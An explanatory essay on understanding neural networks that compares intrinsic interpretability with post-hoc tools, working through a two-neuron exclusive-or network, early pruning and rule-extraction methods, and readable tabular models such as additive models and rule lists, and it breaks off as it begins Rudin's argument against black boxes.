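# Understanding neural networks: simpler models by design, or tools for complex ones

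## What counts as understanding a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a handful to many billions, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Such networks recognise images, play board games and write text. Their builders choose the general shape of the function and the procedure for tuning it, but not the individual numbers, and looking at those numbers seldom reveals why a network gave one answer instead of another. Researchers call the effort to find out why "interpretability", and since the 1980s they have pursued it in two ways. Some build or train the network so that its workings are simple enough to read. Others train it without that constraint and then examine it with separate tools. Comparing the two approaches requires some agreement on what it means to understand a network, which the field has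 never quite reached.

### Neurons, layers and transformers

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. Stanford's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of teaching slides, has an example neuron with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87, and the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, turns this into about 0.70. A simpler and very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

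Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a more capable model.

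Today's language models are mostly transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form convenient for analysis. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, runs through the whole model, and every layer adds to its values. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's. Between the attention layers are MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately. A final step converts the stream into scores for the next token. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding the MLP neurons than the attention heads.

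### Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability

Intrinsic interpretability is transparency built into a model's structure or training, while post-hoc interpretability is the analysis of an already trained model with outside tools. Both can involve examining a network's internals, so the boundary between them is easy to blur. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) draws it with a causal test. A method is intrinsic if the parts people can read lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction, meets the test because changing a question changes some of the predictions. But if someone fits a small decision tree to imitate a trained neural network and uses the tree to explain the network, the method is post-hoc,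 because changing a question in the tree doesn't change the network's output.

Switching off a neuron in an ordinary network (ablation) also changes the output, but nobody designed that neuron to be readable. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a network represents more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis). Gao and colleagues therefore count ablation and similar interventions on a finished model as post-hoc. They grant that these interventions match the model better, locally, than methods that rely on an imitation of it, but they object that many small causal findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. They also count some hybrids as intrinsic, even though a side channel in these models carries information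 around the readable parts. A model can therefore pass the causal test while much of its computation stays unreadable.

The choice between the approaches is largely a trade-off between a model's capability and how faithfully it can be explained. Post-hoc tools don't change training, so the model loses none of its ability, but the explanation may not match what the model computes. Intrinsic designs aim to make the two match, but this has usually made the models less capable. Gao and colleagues describe the older transparent models as too limited for complex language tasks. They think recent designs have narrowed the gap in capability, but add that researchers have tried most of these only at small or moderate scale.

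People use "simplifying" a network to mean three different things. One is using a smaller model, with fewer neurons or layers. Another is constraining a model during training, for instance by forcing most of its weights to zero, though the constrained model can still be very large. The third is fitting a simpler copy, called a surrogate model, to an existing network. Constraint during training is an intrinsic method, and fitting a surrogate is a post-hoc one. Shrinking a model is neither, unless the small model is also readable, and it often isn't. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) looked at attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The networks could not easily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person could not make sense of even those compressed versions.

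### Three senses of transparency, and a stricter test

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and divided transparency into three properties. Simulatability, the most demanding, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense on its own. A decision tree has this property when each branching point matches a plain description, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, training provably reaches a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable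 guarantee for deep networks.

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model with many thousands of inputs is still algorithmically transparent, but nobody can hold it in mind, and if its inputs are complicated combinations of the raw data, the individual weights are hard to interpret too. Lipton concluded that very large linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a clearly labeled weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of transparent models, still sorts them by Lipton's three properties and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

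None of the three shows whether a particular explanation is true. Lipton described a system in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained to imitate human players' explanations, explains the first model's strategy in words. These explanations can sound sensible but have little to do with how the first model picks its moves. A stricter test of any explanation is whether it can be used to predict what the model will do on new inputs and what will happen when someone changes a part inside it. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the model's actual computation.

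Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in testable terms, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. The second half is more lenient, since an engineer can sometimes get a useful result from a partly mistaken account. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) likewise require explanations to be falsifiable. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs.) To test an explanation, a researcher can predict how strongly a component will respond to a new input, or what ablating it will do downstream. A researcher can also build a replacement by hand and see whether the network still works, as one group did in 2020 with the curve detectors in an image model. Sharkey and colleagues admit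 that their field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions without such checks.

### A worked example

Take the example neuron from the Stanford slides and drop the sigmoid. What remains is a linear score with three terms:

score = 0.5 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.9c

Adding 1 to c adds 0.9 to the score, whatever a and b are, so each weight can be understood on its own. A thousand more terms would make the sum tedious to do by hand, but the 0.9 would still mean the same thing.

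Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 when both or neither are. No linear score can compute it. The scores for (0,1) and (1,0) always add up to the same total as the scores for (0,0) and (1,1), so they cannot both be high while the other two are both low. Two ReLU neurons are enough, however, and teaching slides from Wellesley College give suitable weights:

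h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The whole network is nine numbers, counting an output bias of zero, and anyone can run it on paper in a few seconds, so it is as simulatable as a model could be. But its small size doesn't make the weights readable one at a time. All four input weights are 1, yet raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 0 and lowers it by 1 when x₂ is 1. A linear score with a thousand terms is the opposite, too long to simulate by hand but easy to read term by term.

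The hidden neurons also show why the stricter test matters. On these four inputs, h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are on. h₁ could plausibly register that at least one input is on, or count how many are on, and both readings fit the table. We can test them by feeding in (1,1) but overwriting h₁ with 1, its value for (0,1). If h₁ only registers "at least one", nothing relevant has changed and the output should stay at 0. If h₁ is a count, the output should be 1 − 2 = −1, which is what the network gives. A tester who checked only whether the output was above one half would have missed the difference. The label "exclusive-or" also doesn't tell us what to expect for an input like (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs 1. A better account, which covers every possible input, is that the network adds its two inputs, and the output is 0 for a negative sum, climbs with the sum from 0 to 1, and then falls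 at the same rate.

A person chose those weights, and trained networks are less tidy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to enumerate candidate explanations by brute force. They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that do the job alone, and found 85 that did it perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 different labellings of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they then searched the network for places where swapping internal values had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm.

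Interventions can therefore rule out a wrong explanation but still leave many others possible. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to compute several logic gates at once, up to four, so part of the ambiguity may come from a network having more capacity than its task requires. The researchers accept that toy networks may not be representative of large language models, but they think anyone who makes this objection should show why the problem would go away in those models. They also note that a user who wants only prediction and control may not mind having several explanations that work.

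### Understanding the training instead of the weights

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that a trained network has a short explanation. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. The trained network consists of millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew felt they understood how the network tells a cat from a dog.

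Lillicrap and Kording's explanation depends on how far a task can be compressed into rules. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. No such list is known for Go, and any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. They argued that recognising objects is like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. A network that performs as well as a person has to store a great many such facts, so a description short enough to grasp would leave most of them out and perform badly. Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the one physicists use when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of its individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording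 replied that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique.

They presented this as a conjecture. They allowed that someone might yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, but set a demanding standard for it, that a programmer could use it to write a powerful image recogniser directly, without training. The exclusive-or network above meets that standard, since a person can write down its nine numbers. The argument also assumes that understanding requires compactness, which they defended only as true "so far". It is strongest against simulatability. A network might still be decomposable, just as a reader can look up and understand one entry in an encyclopaedia that does not compress into a page. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from something like the opposite conjecture, that trained networks contain implicit explanations which people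 can extract and understand.

Having short training code is also a weaker condition than Lipton's algorithmic transparency, because someone can understand every line of a training program and have no idea what it will produce. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, to address this gap. The theory would take the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find in trained networks and explain how and why they form during training.

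## 1986–1999: pruned networks and extracted rules

Researchers began trying to interpret hidden layers as soon as they had a widely known way to train them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a procedure that works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributes to the error. Hidden units trained this way could come to represent useful features of a task without anyone assigning them a meaning in advance.

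### The family-tree network

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) trained a small network on two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family had twelve people, and the two family trees had the same shape. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts. The network received a person and a relationship, and had to switch on the output unit for everyone who fitted. Given "Colin" and "aunt", it had to switch on two units, because Colin has two aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not encode anyone's age, nationality or relatives.

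The signal from the 24 person units passed through only six hidden units, and Hinton plotted the weights running into each of them. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians, a distinction that most of the others ignored. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of the six encoded a person's sex, which at first surprised him. But every relationship on the list already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the starting person was of little use in predicting it.

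If most units ignore nationality, an English person and the matching Italian have almost the same internal code, so the network should tend to confuse them. After Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, it weakly activated the matching person in the wrong family on each of the other four, though it still got all four right in one run and three in another. He didn't switch units off to see the effect, so his labels for them rest on the pattern of weights and on this one confirmed expectation.

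Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to read. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2%, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This is a small early case of intrinsic interpretability, but it required more computation. He ran 1,500 passes through the examples with this "weight decay", while 573 passes without it were enough to make the error negligible. Weight decay could also backfire, sometimes leading two units to share a job that one could have done. This happened because it in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1.

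### Removing units and weights

The family-tree network had 576 connections, not counting biases, and plotting the weights of anything much bigger was impractical. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) complained that if you open up a network, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They proposed pruning the network, partly to speed up learning and improve results on new data, and partly so that a few rules could describe what was left. They wrote that one might prefer, for the sake of such a description, a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them.

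To choose what to remove, Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the error of the network without it minus the error with it. Computing this directly takes a full run through the training examples for every unit. Instead, they gave each unit's output a multiplier, set to 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and calculated how fast the error would change if the multiplier dropped slightly below 1. Back-propagation gives this rate for all units at once. They trained the network, then repeatedly removed the unit with the lowest relevance and retrained, for a set number of rounds.

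Their test problems were tiny, but some had known answers. In one, a network with two hidden units had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which is enough for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other learned the exception. The first unit's average relevance was 1.49 and the second's was 0.17, so pruning would remove the exception first and leave a network that a single short rule describes. In another problem, seven features described toy trains, and two were enough to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. Pruning the inputs from seven to two found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time.

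Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, pruned single weights instead of units. They ranked the weights by "saliency", an estimate of how much the error would rise if they deleted the weight:

saliency = h × u² / 2

Here u is the weight's trained value and h is the second derivative of the error with respect to the weight, which measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight moves away from that value. The slope is zero at the end of training, so moving the weight a distance d raises the error by about h × d² / 2. Deleting the weight moves it a distance u, to zero, and so raises the error by about h × u² / 2.

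Suppose one weight is 0.5 and has a second derivative of 0.4. Its saliency is 0.4 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.05. Another weight is only 0.1 but has a second derivative of 20, so its saliency is 20 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.1. The method deletes the larger weight first because the network is less sensitive to it, whereas pruning by size alone would delete the smaller weight first.

Le Cun and colleagues deleted parameters from a network that recognised handwritten digits, using a formula to predict how much the deletions would raise its error. They could delete about 1,500 of the 2,578 adjustable parameters and, after retraining, see almost no change in the error on training or test data. The predictions were accurate for about the first 800 deletions and then became too low, partly because the formula treats each deletion as independent of the others.

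That assumption can fail even in a very small network. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1993) trained an exclusive-or network with nine weights and biases. Optimal Brain Damage sometimes deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not repair it. Their own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also accounts for how weights interact and adjusts the remaining ones after each deletion, and it always deleted the right weights. On three artificial logic puzzles, known as the MONK's problems, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without losing accuracy. Hassibi and Stork thought that the underlying rules could be recovered from networks that small. They also cut a network that converts English spelling to pronunciation from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell, but they did not explain what the remaining weights did.

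### Turning a neuron into a rule

Other researchers tried to translate networks into logical rules. The early methods searched each neuron for every combination of inputs that was sure to switch it on, and wrote each one as a rule. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so a neuron with 20 inputs has about a million. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) noticed that a single rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold" could replace many similar rules.

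A neuron with six inputs, A to F, each either 0 or 1, illustrates their method. Its weights are 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and it switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 6.

1. Group similar weights. A, B and C form one group, and D, E and F another.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which is 4.0 for the first group and 0.2 for the second.
3. Drop any group that makes no difference. D, E and F add at most 0.6 between them. A, B and C contribute 0, 4, 8 or 12, and an extra 0.6 never takes the total past 6.
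4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, in case the earlier steps have shifted the point at which neurons switch on. Here nothing needs correcting.
5. Write down what remains: the neuron is on if 4.0 × (the number of A, B and C that are on) is greater than 6.
6. Simplify this to "at least 2 of A, B and C".

Without the M-of-N form, this neuron would need three rules (A and B, A and C, B and C). A neuron that requires any 5 of 10 inputs would need 252 rules.

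The method treats every neuron as either fully on or fully off, which is roughly true of a steep sigmoid. It would misrepresent the first hidden neuron of the exclusive-or network described earlier, whose value can be 0, 1 or 2. It also needs a network that starts out readable. Towell and Shavlik began with rules written by experts, built a network whose units and connections mirrored those rules, trained it on examples, and then extracted the revised rules. They could name the hidden units because the units had started with names, but they had to assume that training had not changed the units' meanings much.

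They tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. One was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins, using 106 sequences of 57 letters. The other was finding splice junctions, the boundaries of segments that the cell cuts out, using 1,000 sequences of 60 letters. The experts' rules alone were right on 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples. On both problems, the extracted M-of-N rules were about as accurate on new examples as the trained networks. The older kind of search produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, and those rules were less accurate.

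Towell and Shavlik trained a network of about 3,000 connections on all the promoter examples, then condensed it into nine rules. Several still contained weights. One requires that 3.8 times the number of matches to one DNA pattern, plus 3.0 times the matches to a second, minus 3.0 times the matches to a third, exceed 10. They called the rules "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network. The rules showed that the network had learned to ignore the part of the experts' theory about the twist of the DNA helix. Two other learning methods had also made little or no use of it.

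The rules were less good as a description of the network. On training examples the network classified correctly, they agreed with it 95% of the time for splice junctions and 98% for promoters. Where the network was wrong, agreement fell to 31% and 10%. The errors are more revealing because any accurate set of rules will agree with an accurate network on most of the cases it gets right, though there were few errors, at least for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik suggested that extraction removes small weights that fit accidents of the training data. That makes the rules better at the task but leaves out part of what the network was doing.

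### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying the network

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed the need for a special kind of network. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree to imitate the network's classifications. It doesn't use the weights, and treats the network as a black box that can classify any input. The tree is a surrogate model, and the method is purely post-hoc.

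TREPAN first relabels the training examples with the network's answers, whether or not they are correct. At each step, it extends the tree at the branch with the most room for improvement, measured as the share of inputs that reach the branch times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 30% of inputs and disagrees with the network on a fifth of them scores 0.06, so it is extended before one that receives 10% and disagrees on half, which scores 0.05. TREPAN then splits the branch using the test that best separates the network's classes there, which can be an M-of-N test.

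An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of examples as it goes deeper, because each question divides them further. TREPAN makes up new inputs that match all the answers so far and has the network label them, so that it always has at least 1,000 examples to work with. It draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, so some made-up inputs may combine features in ways that never occur in practice. LIME and other later surrogate methods also query a model with artificial inputs.

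Craven and Shavlik limited TREPAN's trees to 15 questions and compared them with trees from C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data. Fidelity is the share of test examples on which TREPAN's tree gave the same answer as the network.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
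| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The tree was between 1.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the network, but more accurate than a tree learned from the data alone. This was a good result for anyone who wanted a readable classifier.

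The fidelity figures need a baseline to serve as evidence about the networks. Two classifiers with the accuracies in the promoter row would agree on about 81% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, and TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 85.7%. For the congressional votes, the baseline is about 84% and the tree reached 95.9%, which is much better evidence that it had captured something particular to the network.

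### Four criteria that pull apart

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed the methods of the time and set out four criteria for judging extracted rules. Fidelity is how well the rules agree with the network, and accuracy is how well they classify new examples. Rules are consistent if networks from different training runs yield rules that classify the same examples in the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, still described this as the prevailing framework, but argued that it mixed up two aims. When a network makes a mistake, the rules can either copy it and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou advised ignoring fidelity if the aim is a good readable classifier, and ignoring accuracy if the aim is to understand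 the network.

Fidelity measures only whether an extracted model matches the network's outputs, so even a model with perfect fidelity may not be faithful to how the network computes them. The parts of TREPAN's tree don't correspond to parts of the network, so the tree can't be used to predict what would happen if someone ablated a hidden unit. M-of-N rules can, at least in principle, because each rule stands for a particular neuron.

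Keeping an extracted model both faithful to the network and short was harder, and the difficulty grew with the size of the network. A tree with 15 yes-or-no questions can sort inputs into at most 16 groups. If the network makes finer distinctions, the tree has to grow or get some of them wrong. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that in some domains only a very large tree would match the network closely. Methods that wrote rules for the network's units had the same problem. Towell and Shavlik cite a 1988 study in which Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted over 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

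Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, checked proposed rules instead of generating them, passing ranges of values through a network's layers to test whether a rule could ever fail. A rule that passes is guaranteed to hold, but someone still has to propose a short rule that is true. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) returned to M-of-N rules with modern image networks and searched for the best available trade-off between length and accuracy. Short rules were often very accurate for the final layer, but for the internal layers there was often no rule that was both short and accurate. The paper suggested that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic.

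### McCloskey's objection

Cognitive scientists also used networks as models of the mind, which raised the question of whether a network nobody understood could explain human behavior. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey discussed a network by Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland that had learned to pronounce English words and reproduced many findings about human readers. McCloskey argued that this success did not make the network a theory of reading, because a theory has to identify which features of a mechanism are responsible for which effects, and nobody understood the trained network well enough to do that. He thought networks could be useful in the way that animal models are, as systems that are easier to experiment on than people, but researchers would still have to develop the explanation.

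Hinton had conceded something similar in 1986, remarking that scientists would not normally accept a theory made of a great many statistical "laws" whose predictions required heavy computation. Seidenberg replied to McCloskey in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), arguing that the explanation lies in a few general principles about how networks represent and learn things, and that a particular network shows what follows from those principles in a particular task. Lillicrap and Kording later took much the same position, looking for understanding in the training procedure instead of the weights. Seidenberg's reply is a fair defence of networks in psychology, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know why a particular trained network gave a particular answer.

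### Whether pruning makes units readable

Mozer and Smolensky hoped that a pruned network would be easier to understand, but their examples had only a handful of units. Jonathan Frankle and David Bau tested the idea at a realistic scale in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), using ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. They applied a technique called network dissection, which compares the parts of an image that activate a unit most strongly with regions that people have labelled as, say, a dog or the sky. If the two overlap enough, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

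The number of units that matched a labelled concept stayed about the same until Frankle and Bau had pruned more than 90% of the weights, and then it fell along with accuracy. So most of the weights were unnecessary for the task, but removing them did not produce more readable units. The measure can only detect concepts in the labelled collection, and it assesses each unit separately. A pruned network could still be easier to follow because each unit has fewer connections to trace, and researchers have since used pruning to isolate the circuit behind a single behaviour.

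## From 2001: transparent models for tabular data and their cost in accuracy

Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were at most 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks they imitated. Someone who mainly wanted a readable classifier and could accept that loss might skip the network and train a readable model directly on the data. Researchers have tried this mostly with tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a named measurement. They disagree about how much accuracy they give up by doing so.

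### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, sorted people who analyse data into two cultures. One assumes that the data came from a process of a known form, such as a linear equation plus random noise, and estimates the numbers in the equation. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he wanted more to join the second.

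He accepted that simple equations are easy to read but argued that they usually predict less well. Part of his evidence came from random forests, a method that grows 50 or 100 decision trees, with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. He compared forests with single trees from CART, a tree-growing program from 1984, on ten datasets. Five of the results, as the percentage of test cases each method got wrong, were:

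| Dataset | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the "Occam dilemma" and advised people to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", which is the post-hoc approach.

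Bruce Hoadley, one of the statisticians invited to comment, had seen no such conflict. He designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, where his readable additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's 2,000-weight neural network on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that such results are the norm, and that Breiman was misled by comparing forests with models that were too crude, such as CART, which chooses one question at a time and never revises earlier choices to find a better tree overall.

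The US defence research agency DARPA later drew the conflict as a chart, with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning was at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees were at the opposite end. The chart appeared in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA's 2016 call for proposals for a programme that began in 2017. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that the chart was not based on data and that neither axis had units. She also doubted that comparing a 1984 decision-tree program with 2018 deep learning was a fair way to judge readable models. DARPA did not claim to have measured anything, and Turek's slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, label the trade-off "notional". But the programme aimed to improve on the trade-off, so DARPA assumed that one existed.

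### Additive models

A generalized additive model is a sum, like a linear model, but it replaces each weight with a curve. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the general form, including a term that depends on two inputs together:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

The curves can bend to fit the data. Rudin's example is the risk of reoffending, which falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that a straight line cannot fit. The paired terms cover cases where the effect of one input depends on another, as in exclusive-or. Modellers usually stop at pairs because a person can read a two-input term as a coloured grid, while a three-input term has no equally simple picture.

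Suppose a hospital uses such a model to estimate the risk that a patient will die of pneumonia. The numbers here are invented.

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −3.0 |
| Age | 70 | +0.9 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 95 | +0.6 |
| Breaths per minute | 30 | +0.5 |
| Age and breathing rate together | 70 and 30 | +0.3 |
| Total | | −0.7 |

The sigmoid function turns the total of −0.7 into a risk of about 33%. For a 40-year-old patient with the same blood pressure and breathing rate, the age term might be −0.4 and the paired term zero, giving a total of −2.3 and a risk of about 9%. The table explains the prediction faithfully because it is the whole calculation. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable. The best-known modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns its curves with ensemble methods but still adds up separate terms.

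However, different sets of curves can sometimes give the same predictions. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, John (2025) describes several ways this can happen and asks researchers to be more cautious about calling these models interpretable. In the example above, we could add 0.3 to the age term for everyone over 65 and subtract 0.3 from the paired term for the same people. This would change both graphs without changing any predictions. A reader who looked only at the age graph could then misjudge how much age matters.

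### The pneumonia case

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. A neural network reached 0.86, and logistic regression, a linear model with a sigmoid at the end, reached 0.77.

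But a rule-learning program trained on the same data learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them more likely to survive than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that was saving them. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned, so they preferred logistic regression.

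Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model that included terms for pairs of variables. Its AUC was about 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for random forests and boosted trees (long sequences of small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), so the readable model was no less accurate. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this effect was a separate term that a doctor could see and then delete or redraw.

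The case is good evidence that people can find and repair a dangerous pattern in a readable model. But recognizing the danger required knowing how hospitals treat asthma, and everyone might miss a less surprising error. The graph also misleads about the disease even though it describes the model correctly, much like Lipton's example of vaccination and flu.

### Rule lists and the COMPAS score

In a rule list, the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

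1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this list from records in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

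share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of an extra rule. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a three-rule list gets 34% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that cut the errors to 33.5% would bring the total to 0.375, so CORELS would leave it out. At this price a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place.

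CART and similar programs add conditions one at a time and may use 200 where five would be enough. CORELS proves that no other list in its search space has a lower total. Checking every list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. For the Broward County data, the search took less than a minute.

Rudin compared the list with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, while the list needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, yet the two had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. Having more inputs also creates more chances for error. If the people filling in the COMPAS form got 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the forms would contain at least one mistake.

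COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret and much longer questionnaire predicted no better than three short rules. Rudin cites other studies that found complex learned models about as accurate as readable ones at this task.

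### Rudin's argument against black boxes

Rudin's paper made the case that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if they can avoid it. The argument has four main premises:

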